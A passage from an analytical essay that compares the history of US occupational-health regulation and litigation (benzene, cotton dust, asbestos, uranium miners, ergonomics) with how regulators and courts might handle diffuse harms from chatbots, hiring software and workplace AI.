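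Little evidence supports three hours in particular. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, so its results don't show the effects of sessions that long. No published trial seems to have compared two hours with three. The best argument for limiting long sessions is OpenAI's acknowledgment in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. That suggests limiting the length of a single conversation, perhaps to much less than three hours.

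A reminder is also weaker than a limit, because the user can dismiss it and carry on. A 2014 study of online gambling by Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths gives a rough idea of the effect. It looked at a slot-machine site that began showing players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. Before the change, 5 of about 4,200 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there. Afterwards 45 did, a ninefold increase, but players still continued in about 99 percent of sessions.

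Compulsory limits have also had problems. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of video games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined about seven billion hours of play on Chinese accounts and found no fall in heavy gaming after the rule. They could not separate children's accounts from adults', so they may have missed an effect on children.

### Separate limits for the young

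An age limit sets the permitted dose at zero for one group and leaves everyone else without a limit. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Character.AI, a companion service, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day for a few weeks.

Age limits assume that young people are more sensitive, which is plausible, and that their sensitivity drops at a known age, which is much harder to show. In 2022 Amy Orben and colleagues found in British surveys that, at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 and 15 for boys, and 19 for both, heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later. These results don't imply a cut-off at 16 or 18, and the study was not about chatbots.

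Uranium mining shows how a separate limit for one group can go wrong. Early studies found no clear excess of lung cancer among Native American miners, who smoked little. Some people concluded that non-smokers could do most of the underground work, or work under a looser limit or no limit. By 1974 these miners had 11 lung cancer deaths against 2.6 expected. *Mortality among Navajo uranium miners* (1995) followed 757 men to 1990 and found 3.3 times the expected number of lung cancer deaths. The first analyses had covered too few deaths over too short a time. Regulators could make a similar mistake with chatbots if they take the absence of early cases among adults with no history of mental illness as proof that those adults are safe.

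Age limits also depend on knowing users' ages. In 2022 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account that gave their age as 18 or over. Under California's law, a child with such an account would probably get no reminder unless the company had learned her age in some other way.

### The four-fifths rule

Guidelines that four US federal agencies issued in 1978 measure bias in hiring by comparing the rate at which an employer selects each group with the rate for the group with the highest rate. Regulators generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of discriminatory effect. If an employer selects 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, the ratio is 0.76 and the employer may have to justify its method.

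The 80 percent figure has a history much like that of the ACGIH's list. Dan Biddle, a consultant on employment testing, traces it to a panel that advised California's fair employment commission in the early 1970s. Some members wanted 70 percent and others 90, and they settled on 80.

A ratio of selection rates measures the harm itself, like counting cancers among miners instead of measuring the air in the mine. A regulator who uses it doesn't need a dose-response curve, but does need enough cases. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain it. If a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths threshold. Yet the gap is seven times what chance typically produces, and 500 fewer women were selected than would have been at the men's rate. The guidelines allow for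 both situations, so the threshold works as a rule of thumb for where to look, not as a safe level.

Small gaps can also add up. Suppose one program screens applications, a second tests the remaining applicants and a third scores their video interviews, and each selects women at 0.85 times the rate for men. Each program passes on its own, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.61. This is why the federal guidelines start with the whole process. An audit of a single product would miss the problem, much as one air sample covers only a small part of a miner's day.

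The rule has lost much of its federal backing. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law against unintended discriminatory effects, which the ratio detects.

New York City's audit law requires a measurement but sets no limit, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 complies once it publishes the result. The check of 391 employers showed that publication is rare. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while his auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The city relied on complaints from applicants and had received two in two years.

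### Lifts, videos and practice

Physical strain is the AI harm that fits the uranium model best, because there is already an established way to measure the dose. Since the early 1990s, NIOSH has published an equation for how much a worker can safely lift. It starts from 51 pounds in ideal conditions and reduces the weight as the work gets harder. At one lift a minute through a full shift, the weight falls to about 38 pounds, and at four a minute to about 23. When warehouse software raises the pace, it raises the dose, and the company's records show by how much. But there is no legal limit. OSHA issued a rule on such injuries in 2000, and Congress repealed it within months.

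Content moderators' exposure can be measured, but how much harm a given exposure causes isn't known. Contractors can record which videos a moderator watched, for how long and how violent they were, which is more than anyone knew about what a miner inhaled in 1950. It isn't clear which part of that record matters most. It may be total hours, the number of violent videos, or a single video of a child that stays with the moderator for years. If it is the last, a limit on hours would do little good. A contractor that compared its logs with moderators' answers to regular questions about sleep and mood could begin to find out within a year or two, since these harms appear much faster than cancer.

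Loss of skill may call for a minimum instead of a maximum. Regulators sometimes test workers when their surroundings are a poor guide to exposure. OSHA's lead standard requires employers to test workers' blood and move anyone above a set level to other work. American gastroenterology societies expect doctors to find adenomas in at least 35 percent of screening colonoscopies, up from 25 percent before 2024. A hospital could apply a similar benchmark to examinations done with the AI software switched off. Nobody yet knows how many unassisted examinations a doctor needs to do each month to stay above it.

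## What a regulator has to prove

When plastics manufacturers challenged the vinyl chloride limit in 1975, Tom Clark let OSHA act on evidence that pointed to a danger without proving it. Five years later, the Supreme Court required more in a case about benzene, a liquid used to make motor fuel, solvents and detergents. More than a million Americans breathed small amounts of it at work. OSHA has had to meet the test from that case ever since.

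### Benzene

High concentrations of benzene damage the blood, and Massachusetts limited it to 35 parts per million (ppm) in 1948. In 1971 OSHA adopted a private standards body's limit of 10 ppm. NIOSH saw a possible link with leukaemia in 1974, but every known case had followed very heavy exposure, so it did not ask for a lower limit. In April 1977 it reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked in the 1940s at two Ohio factories that made plastic film. It also wrongly suggested that their exposure had generally been 15 ppm or less. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, which a court blocked, and then made 1 ppm the permanent limit in February 1978.

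OSHA assumed that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proves otherwise, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage without calculating how many workers would die at 10 ppm. It asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two people every six years in a workforce of 30,000. OSHA answered that nobody could quantify the benefit precisely and that it had to choose the most protective level.

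The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sued and won. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free. Before setting a limit, OSHA had to find that existing conditions posed a significant risk and that a change would reduce it.

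Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2 percent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call it significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to choose where to draw the line. The agency had to show only that a significant risk was more likely than not, and it could lean towards caution where reputable scientists supported its assumptions. The U.S. Supreme Court opinion cites Clark's vinyl chloride ruling as an example of the leeway judges should allow.

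Only four justices accepted the requirement of significant risk, and only three joined the passage with the illustrations. William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had no right to hand such a decision to an agency. OSHA still came to treat a risk of one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant.

The industry's estimate came fairly close to that mark. Two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers is one for every 90,000 years of work, or one per 2,000 workers over 45 years. OSHA later estimated 95 cases of leukaemia per 1,000 workers, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation. The figures are so far apart partly because the industry's estimate covered actual workers, many of them exposed to much less than 10 ppm, while OSHA's assumed exposure at the full legal limit for a whole career.

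Better data arrived after the ruling. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) estimated the total exposure of each worker in the Ohio group from old air samples. Leukaemia deaths were 3.4 times the expected number overall, but close to normal among workers with less than 40 ppm-years of exposure and about 66 times normal among those with 400 or more. A career at 10 ppm comes to 450 ppm-years. The study had only nine leukaemia deaths, which makes the figure for the top group very rough, but it provided the dose-response relationship that OSHA had lacked in 1978.

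OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the limit of 1 ppm from December of that year, with a short-term ceiling of 5 ppm. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan calculated in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* (1989) that exposures above 1 ppm during the delay, from 1978 to 1987, would eventually cause 30 to 490 deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because they took the risk per unit of exposure from three studies.

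Nicholson and Landrigan concluded that courts should accept strong evidence even when it is incomplete. The oil industry held that the ruling made regulators rely on facts rather than speculation, and the 1987 limit, which had a proper risk estimate behind it, did survive. The Court was responsible for only part of the delay. OSHA did not formally begin its second attempt until July 1983, three years after the ruling, and then took a little over four years to finish.

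Proving significant risk did not produce a safe limit either. *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), in the industrial hygiene magazine *The Synergist*, reports that OSHA itself predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, ten times the Court's illustrative figure for significant risk. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it judged that industry could not feasibly go lower.

### Cotton dust

The next major case, over cotton dust, was about feasibility. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung. In the early years, a worker's chest tightens on Mondays, after a weekend away from the mill. Later the symptoms spread to other days, and in the worst cases the damage is permanent. The government estimated that 35,000 current and former mill workers, or one in twelve, had the most disabling form.

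In 1978 OSHA set a limit of 200 micrograms of fine cotton dust per cubic metre of air for making yarn, with looser limits for weaving and other work. The industry had asked for 500 micrograms in yarn mills and a textile union for 100. OSHA had a survey of mill workers that plotted illness against dust, which implied that about 25 percent of workers would have at least mild byssinosis, a lung disease caused by the dust, at 500 micrograms and about 13 percent at 200. OSHA rejected the industry's figure because it would leave too many people ill, and the union's because the mills did not have the technology to reach it.

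The manufacturers argued that OSHA also had to show that the benefits were reasonable in relation to the cost, which it had put at $656.5 million. The Carter administration and the unions answered that Congress had already settled that question when it told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible". The Supreme Court agreed with the administration and the unions, 5 to 3, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Justice William Brennan cited the dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". OSHA therefore has to prove that a risk is significant and that industry can meet the limit, but not that the benefits justify the cost.

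Brennan also thought OSHA had plainly passed the benzene test, and wrote that it was hard to imagine what more the agency could have done. Byssinosis was much easier to prove than leukaemia. It was common, its pattern was distinctive, and it appeared in people who were still working in dust that OSHA could measure, whereas the leukaemia risk had to be inferred from a handful of deaths after heavy exposure in the 1940s.

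The limit is usually counted as one of OSHA's great successes, though the figures should be treated with caution. *Regulations at Work* (Feldman, 2011), a chapter for the advocacy group Public Citizen, compares an official estimate of 51,290 cases in 1978 with 1,710 found in a 1983 study, a fall of 97 percent. OSHA's own review, *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000), gives a different sequence of figures.

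| | Share of cotton workers with byssinosis | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 20% | 50,000 |
| 1978, just before the limit | 12% | 12,000 |
| After the limit | 0.68% | 700 |

On these figures, most of the fall in cases came before the limit existed. The industry employed fewer people by 1978, and some firms had already cleaned their air because studies had confirmed the disease and OSHA had announced that it would act. The limit can be credited with at most the fall from 12,000 to 700, which is still a 94 percent drop. The rate ended up below 1 percent, which is odd because OSHA's curve predicted 13 percent at the legal limit. The new machines may have cut dust well below the limit, and sick workers may have left or moved to cleaner jobs. The curve may also have overestimated the risk.

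The manufacturers had predicted ruin, and Feldman quotes a spokesman for their trade association who called the problem "grossly exaggerated" and said it affected 1 percent of workers. OSHA had forecast capital costs of $550 million, at the low end of the estimates, but its review put the actual figure at $153 million in the same 1977 dollars. Mills met the limit largely by buying faster and cleaner machinery, which they might have bought eventually anyway, and the industry's productivity grew faster afterwards. By 2000, nobody who commented on the rule wanted to abolish it.

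OSHA limited cotton dust, but the dust itself may not have caused the lung damage. The CDC describes later NIOSH experiments in which loss of lung function rose with the amount of airborne endotoxin, a poison released by bacteria on the cotton, and not with the amount of dust. The dust limit worked because removing dust also removed most of the endotoxin. A regulator may similarly be able to limit some measurable feature of a chatbot before anyone knows exactly which part of a long conversation does the damage, provided that the feature rises and falls with the cause.

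### Ergonomics

Strain injuries such as chronic back pain and carpal tunnel syndrome build up through repeated lifting, reaching and typing. No single substance causes them, and people also get them from sport, gardening and aging. They are the closest match to the diffuse AI harms among all the hazards OSHA has tried to regulate.

A Republican labor secretary began work on a rule on strain injuries in 1990. After years of resistance in Congress, OSHA issued it on 14 November 2000, in the last weeks of the Clinton administration. The rule set no exposure limit. When a worker reported a strain injury, the employer had to check whether the job exceeded certain thresholds, such as four hours a day of steady keyboard or mouse use, or lifting 75 pounds at once. If it did, the employer had to protect most of the worker's pay for up to 90 days during recovery and look for ways to make the job safer.

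OSHA argued that strain injuries caused about 600,000 workers to miss work every year, and that the rule would bring about $9 billion a year in benefits and cost half as much. In January 2001 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, supported OSHA's main premise, finding that heavy physical demands at work raised the risk of such injuries and that well-designed programmes could reduce it. Eric Frumin, who had been safety director of a textile workers' union, told the Center for Public Integrity that the rule would have given tens of millions of people without a union a way to challenge abusive workloads.

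Employers replied that a worker who hurt his back gardening could set off the whole process at work. They thought the rule was too vague for a company to know when it had done enough, and objected that the pay protection overrode state workers' compensation systems. Some business groups estimated the cost at more than $100 billion a year.

The objection about causes was weaker than it sounded, since asbestos was no less dangerous to insulators who also smoked. But the rule was open to that objection because a single injury could trigger the employer's duties, and it is usually impossible to tell what caused a single back injury. California's rule has had a more defensible trigger since 1997 because it requires something closer to a cluster of cases than a single complaint. It applies when at least two people doing the same repetitive work at the same site develop diagnosed injuries within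 a year.

Congress cancelled the ergonomics rule in March 2001, so no court ever decided whether OSHA had proved its case. It used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets simple majorities in both houses cancel a new regulation if the president agrees. The Senate and the House voted early that month, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 20 March. This was the first time a rule had been cancelled this way. The law also forbids OSHA to issue a substantially similar rule without new permission from Congress.

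Since then OSHA has had to rely on the general duty clause, which requires every employer to keep its workplace free of recognised serious hazards. As John Howard, the director of NIOSH, explains in *OSHA Standards-Setting* (2010), the agency has to prove, one employer at a time, that the hazard was recognised, that it was linked to the injuries, and that a feasible remedy existed. Results in court have been mixed. OSHA can still use the clause against warehouses where software sets the pace of work. In December 2024 Amazon settled cases over strain injuries at ten of its sites, paying $145,000 and agreeing to ergonomic measures nationwide. The penalty was trivial for a company of Amazon's size, and the promised measures probably matter more.

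### Seven years and nine months

The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) measured how long OSHA took to develop each of 58 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years, with an average of seven years and nine months. At that average pace, a chatbot rule begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be issued in August 2030.

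Much of that time goes into gathering proof. OSHA needs a risk assessment for each hazard and has to study feasibility industry by industry, often by visiting workplaces, which can refuse entry. Courts also require it to have substantial evidence, whereas most agencies need only show that they did not act arbitrarily. Congress and successive presidents have added reviews of costs and of the effects on small businesses. The White House took 921 days to review a proposal on silica, although it is supposed to finish within 120. The auditors also blamed OSHA for often switching priorities. Howard notes that OSHA has issued fewer health standards since the early 1980s under presidents of both parties, so hostility to regulation cannot be the whole explanation.

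In 1989 OSHA tried to avoid proving its case one substance at a time by tightening or introducing limits for 376 chemicals in a single rule. It based the rule mostly on other bodies' recommendations and estimated that the limits would save 683 lives a year. An appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each chemical, that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible. The judges accepted that a joint rule might have been the only practical way to update the limits, but said that only Congress could allow it. Most of the old limits took effect again. An AI regulator under the same test might have to prove its case for every product, and perhaps for every new version.

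Deadlines speed up rulemaking. The nine of the 58 standards that had a timetable set by Congress or a court took 55 months on average, while the other 49 must have averaged about 100. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because Congress excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine, and Congress may have chosen hazards that were easier to deal with. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* describes a 2012 hearing at which the Republican Mike Enzi objected that scientists, not Congress, should set the timing. Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012) reports two other concerns, that haste leaves the public less time to comment and that hazards without a deadline have to wait.

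OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but the auditors found that it had not done so since 1983 because the evidence the law requires is hard to assemble. It tried again in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested, which the Supreme Court blocked in January 2022. Since even a rule responding to a pandemic was blocked, a gradual harm is unlikely to qualify for an emergency standard.

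### Who has to prove what about AI

In the benzene case, OSHA wanted industry to prove that 10 ppm was safe. Stevens did not object to that in principle, but he concluded that Congress had meant to leave the burden of proof on the agency in this law, because it had put the burden on companies in some other laws on toxic substances. AI laws also differ on who bears the burden of proof.

The European Union puts much of the burden on companies, at least for hiring. Before a company sells software for ranking job applicants, the AI Act requires it to assess the software's risks, examine the data for bias, test its accuracy, and keep a technical file that officials can demand. But the company checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for bias, such as four fifths. The same rules apply to software that assigns tasks to workers or monitors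 them. The postponement to December 2027, which the Commission proposed partly because the technical standards were late, covers all these duties.

Most companion chatbots fall outside the EU's high-risk category, so their makers need no such file. The main protection is a ban, in force since February 2025, on manipulative techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The law's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, which few laws do. But officials would have to prove the manipulation, the change in the user's behaviour and the harm, which would put them in much the same position as OSHA with benzene. An official investigating hiring software could start by asking for the file.

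Colorado began close to the European approach and moved away from it. Its 2024 law required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using AI this way had to assess its impact every year, and courts would presume that a company that did all the law required had taken reasonable care. Businesses objected to the cost and to the vagueness of "reasonable care". Legislators delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people that software is involved, explain decisions that go against them, and offer a review by a person.

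Under the new Colorado law, the woman with sixty refusals would at least learn that software had ranked her. But sixty separate explanations would not show her a pattern across applicants. The yearly assessments were the part of the old law most likely to reveal one.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled. Auditors could produce useful evidence if they look at effects on users as well as security and catastrophic risks, but a voluntary agreement does not require a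 company to change a product because of what the auditors find.

| | Who produces the evidence | What officials must prove in order to act |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA exposure limit | OSHA | A significant risk, and a feasible limit |
| EU high-risk rules, including hiring | The company, before sale | That the company's assessment or safeguards fall short |
| EU ban on manipulation | Officials | Manipulation, and actual or likely significant harm |
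| Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced | The company, every year | A lack of reasonable care |
| Colorado's 2026 law | The company, after a decision against someone | A missing notice, explanation or review |
| White House commitments | Auditors whom the company hires | Not applicable, as there is no legal duty |

None of these laws addresses the radiologist who is losing her skill. A hospital that buys the software does not have to test its doctors without it, and the software's maker has no obvious reason to pay for a study that might count against the product.

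### A chatbot and the one-in-a-thousand test

Suppose that a regulator did have to prove a significant risk from chatbots, and that heavy use raised the chance of a first psychotic episode by a tenth. At the usual rate of 25 in 100,000 a year, the extra risk would be 2.5 in 100,000 a year, far below the threshold of one in a thousand. Over 45 years of heavy use, it would be about 1.1 in 1,000, just above the threshold. OSHA counts risk over 45 years because its statute requires it to protect people exposed to a hazard throughout their working lives. No AI law specifies a period, and in this example the choice of period would determine whether the risk counted as significant.

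The calculation is crude, since psychosis mostly begins in youth and nobody knows whether the risk would persist for decades. Proving the increase would be harder. By the rough formula for cohort studies, detecting a relative risk of 1.1 takes about 820 expected cases. That would mean following some 3.3 million heavy users for a year and comparing their rate of psychosis with an already known normal rate. At ChatGPT's size in late 2025, its users as a whole accumulated that many person-years on the service in less than two days. None of the laws described here requires anyone to combine OpenAI's records of use with the records of illness held by hospitals and insurers.

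## Lawsuits and company records

A lawsuit can make such records public. In American courts, each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial, a procedure called discovery, and a jury may then learn what a company knew and when. But for most of the twentieth century, workers with an occupational disease could seldom use discovery against their employer because they had given up the right to sue.

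### A bargain made for accidents

*The Development of the Black Lung Act* (Barth, 1987) describes the law before workers' compensation. An injured worker had to prove in court that his employer had been negligent. Employers had strong defences, cases took years, and a few workers won large awards while others got nothing. Beginning with Wisconsin and New York in 1911, the states replaced these suits with workers' compensation. The employer paid a proportion of the lost wages regardless of fault, and in return the worker gave up the right to sue him.

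The bargain suits an injury such as a fall from a scaffold, where the date, the employer and the harm are clear. With a disease, Barth writes, the two sides could dispute whether the worker was ill, which illness he had, and whether the job had caused it. The worker no longer had to prove fault, but he still had to prove cause, which was usually the hard part for a disease. Even a state that compensated coal miners for dust disease might pay them less. Pennsylvania, for example, put them in a separate scheme with a ceiling of $75 a month.

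The bargain also kept company files closed. Since the employer paid whatever he had known, nobody had much reason to ask what he knew.

### The dial painters' deadline

From 1917 the United States Radium Corporation in Orange, New Jersey, employed young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint. The women shaped their brushes between their lips and swallowed a little paint each time. By the mid-1920s several had died and others had decaying jaws. New Jersey's compensation law covered only a short list of diseases, and legislators did not add the disease caused by radium until 1926, too late for women who had left years earlier.

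The women could therefore sue, but the state allowed them only two years from the injury. Grace Fryer, who had left the factory in 1920, did not find a lawyer who would take her case until 1927. He argued that the two years should start when she learned that radium was the cause, and that the radium in her bones was still injuring her. The company settled with her and four others in June 1928, before any court ruled on the argument. Each woman got $10,000, a pension of $600 a year and her medical costs.

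The company had good reason to suspect the paint. In 1924 it had hired Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist, who found radioactive dust all over the factory and blamed radium for the illnesses. The company's president refused to let him publish, and the state labour department received a summary claiming that every girl was in perfect condition. Drinker was angry when he learned of the summary, and he published his findings in 1925, before any lawyer had the chance to uncover them.

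Asbestos workers ran into the same deadline. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a study by the research institute RAND, reports that many state courts at first dated the injury to the worker's first exposure, so his time to sue had run out decades before he felt ill. Legislatures later changed the rule so that the time to sue began when he knew, or should have known, that he was injured. But a man whose X-ray showed scarring then had to sue promptly even if he felt well, and because the law allowed only one claim per wrong, he could get nothing more if he later developed cancer. Many states now allow a second suit for the cancer.

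A chatbot user who slid into dependence over two years would face the same question of when his clock had started.

### Clarence Borel and his suppliers

Clarence Borel had installed insulation, mostly in Texas, since 1936. He testified that he blew dust out of his nose by the handful after work, and that the men on the job told each other the dust dissolved when it reached the lungs. In January 1969 doctors told him he had asbestosis. That October he sued eleven companies that had made the insulation. Workers' compensation law shielded a worker's employer from lawsuits but not the employer's suppliers.

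Borel died before the trial, and his widow took his place. Four companies settled, and the judge dismissed a fifth. The jury found the other six liable and put the total damages at $79,436. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must test its own products. No manufacturer had warned insulators during Borel's career or tested what its products did to them. Wisdom accepted that nobody could tell whose dust had made Borel ill, since each exposure could add to the damage. The six companies were therefore jointly liable for everything the earlier settlements had not covered, and Borel's widow did not have to show how much of the harm each had caused.

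A published 1945 survey of insulators in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had done the job for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer to appear.

### Letters from the 1930s

Borel's lawyers won mainly with published studies, which showed what the makers should have known. In 1977 other lawyers obtained the papers of Sumner Simpson, who had been president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan. In October 1935 Simpson wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. In a 1949 report, a Johns-Manville doctor advised against telling workers about early asbestosis on their X-rays as long as they felt well.

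The asbestos manufacturers objected that their knowledge of illness among factory workers was irrelevant to insulators. According to RAND, the lawyers then looked for evidence that the companies knew insulators were falling ill too. The company records also weakened the rule that workers' compensation barred employees from suing their employers. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let an employee sue Johns-Manville for allegedly hiding his disease from him while it got worse, and lawyers in several other states also found ways around the rule.

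In 1991, California's Supreme Court ruled that a maker could defeat a claim over a missing warning by showing that scientists had not known of the risk at the time, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Makers of Hazardous Products Get Legal Shield* (1991). The ruling made proof of knowledge more important. Asbestos companies would have struggled to show that the risk was unknown. Gee and Greenberg note that American and Canadian insurers were already refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918.

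### Bankruptcy and the bill

Johns-Manville was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy on 26 August 1982, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. Gee and Greenberg cite a former director who later argued that research, warnings and strict dust control would have saved lives and probably the shareholders' money too. A trust took over the claims in 1988 and soon ran short of money. From 2001 it paid five cents for each dollar of a claim's agreed value.

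By the end of 2002, more than 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims, which had cost businesses and insurers more than $70 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Rand Study* (2005). Claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, while 31 cents went to defence costs and 27 cents to the claimants' own lawyers and related expenses. The average cost was about $96,000 per claimant, of which the claimant received about $40,000.

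The average covers widely different cases. Law firms screened workers near their workplaces, filed hundreds of claims together and settled them as a group. RAND reports that some companies paid a few hundred dollars on almost every claim without examining any closely. Many claimants had scarring but no loss of lung function, and paying them left less money for people who would develop cancer later.

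Borel's victory did not settle the question for later workers. A Texas federal judge tried to make the findings in his case binding on manufacturers in subsequent suits, but the manufacturers appealed to the Fifth Circuit and largely won in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* in 1982.

### Whether the suits ended asbestos

The lawsuits came too late to explain the first American asbestos limits. The appeals court decided Borel's case in September 1973, more than a year after OSHA issued its full standard, and Simpson's letters surfaced only in 1977.

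The lawsuits seem to have done more than regulation to end the use of asbestos. Americans used about 800,000 tonnes of it in 1973. By 1989, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban nearly all asbestos, use had already fallen by more than 90 percent. The appeals court that had upheld Borel's verdict threw out most of the ban in 1991, but use kept falling. The EPA did not ban the last type still being imported until 2024. Fear of being sued is the obvious explanation for why companies stopped using a product that was still legal.

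Asbestos use also fell in Europe, where workers sued much less often. Gee and Greenberg report that imports into the European Union were above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 and had fallen to 100,000 by 1993. American use fell by a similar proportion, about nine tenths, over the same years. But several European countries banned asbestos in that period. Lawsuits probably did in the United States much of what bans did in Europe, although some of the decline would have happened without either, because buyers on both continents had heard about the cancers.

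### More likely than not

Someone who sues over an illness has to prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause the illness, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this person's illness. In a civil case, the standard for both is "more likely than not", or a probability above one half.

Many American judges look for a relative risk greater than 2, because the attributable fraction among exposed people exceeds one half only above that level. A federal appeals court did so in 1995, and the Texas Supreme Court in 1997, in cases over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects. Selikoff's insulators, with a relative risk of 6.8, would have easily met that threshold.

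Suppose instead that heavy chatbot use raises the risk of depression by a fifth, so that 1,200 heavy users in some city become depressed rather than 1,000. The chatbot caused 200 of these cases, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only one in six. If the 1,200 people have only statistical evidence, they all lose, and the company pays nothing for the 200 illnesses it caused. At a relative risk of 2.2 there would be 2,200 cases, and all 2,200 people could win, including the 1,000 whom the product did not harm. The rule makes companies pay too little for small risks and too much for large ones.

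Not every court applies the threshold strictly. In a 1992 case over an asbestos worker's colon cancer, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a figure below 2 could be enough if other evidence, such as the absence of other risk factors, also supported causation. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that an exposure may bring forward an illness that a person would have had later anyway. The attributable fraction doesn't count that as harm, so the true share of people whom the exposure injured may be larger.

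Legislators can drop the requirement to prove specific causation. In 1990 Congress offered $100,000 to uranium miners with lung cancer if their exposure passed a threshold, without requiring proof of fault either. Since 2000 miners have qualified with either 40 working level months of exposure or a year of work in the mines. Bertke and colleagues found that 40 working level months raise the risk by 53 percent on average, an attributable fraction of about 35 percent. Most miners at that level would lose in a court that insisted on a relative risk of 2. Congress decided to pay them anyway, but only after the government had failed to protect them for decades.

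### The social media trials

In lawsuits over social media, juries and companies haven't always waited for an estimate of relative risk. A 20-year-old Californian, known in court as K.G.M., started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She blamed Meta and Google for addicting her and worsening her mental health. The companies replied that nobody could attribute complex mental health problems to their apps. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed jurors internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping children and teenagers. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found in March 2026 that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. In California a substantial factor need not be the only cause.

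Discovery in a related federal case produced evidence closer to epidemiology, a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, people in the study who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed. Meta may be right, since people who agree to give up an app may expect to feel better. Still, the company had compared exposed with unexposed people, and outsiders learned of the result only because school districts had sued.

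State governments avoided having to prove specific causation by using consumer-protection law. Under it, an attorney general can argue that a company misled the public about safety without proving that the product made any particular child ill. On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial, Meta settled such claims with 47 states. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Meta will pay them up to $17.1 billion, and Texas will separately get more than $1 billion.

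Meta also agreed to change its products. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and no push notifications during school hours, according to The Star's *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Meta (2026) says teenagers can't turn off the time limits. These are in effect exposure limits that a court can enforce. The states obtained them less than three years after most of them sued in October 2023, whereas OSHA took almost eight years on average to issue a standard. The states never had to produce a dose-response curve, but without one nobody knows whether two hours is the right number.

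A settlement also covers only the parties and terms agreed on. New Mexico, which had won a $375 million jury verdict against Meta in March, did not join the Meta settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the deal was weaker than what his state had already secured (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Roughly $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on what Snap, TikTok and YouTube do. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue (EPIC, 2026, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*).

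### Suits over chatbots

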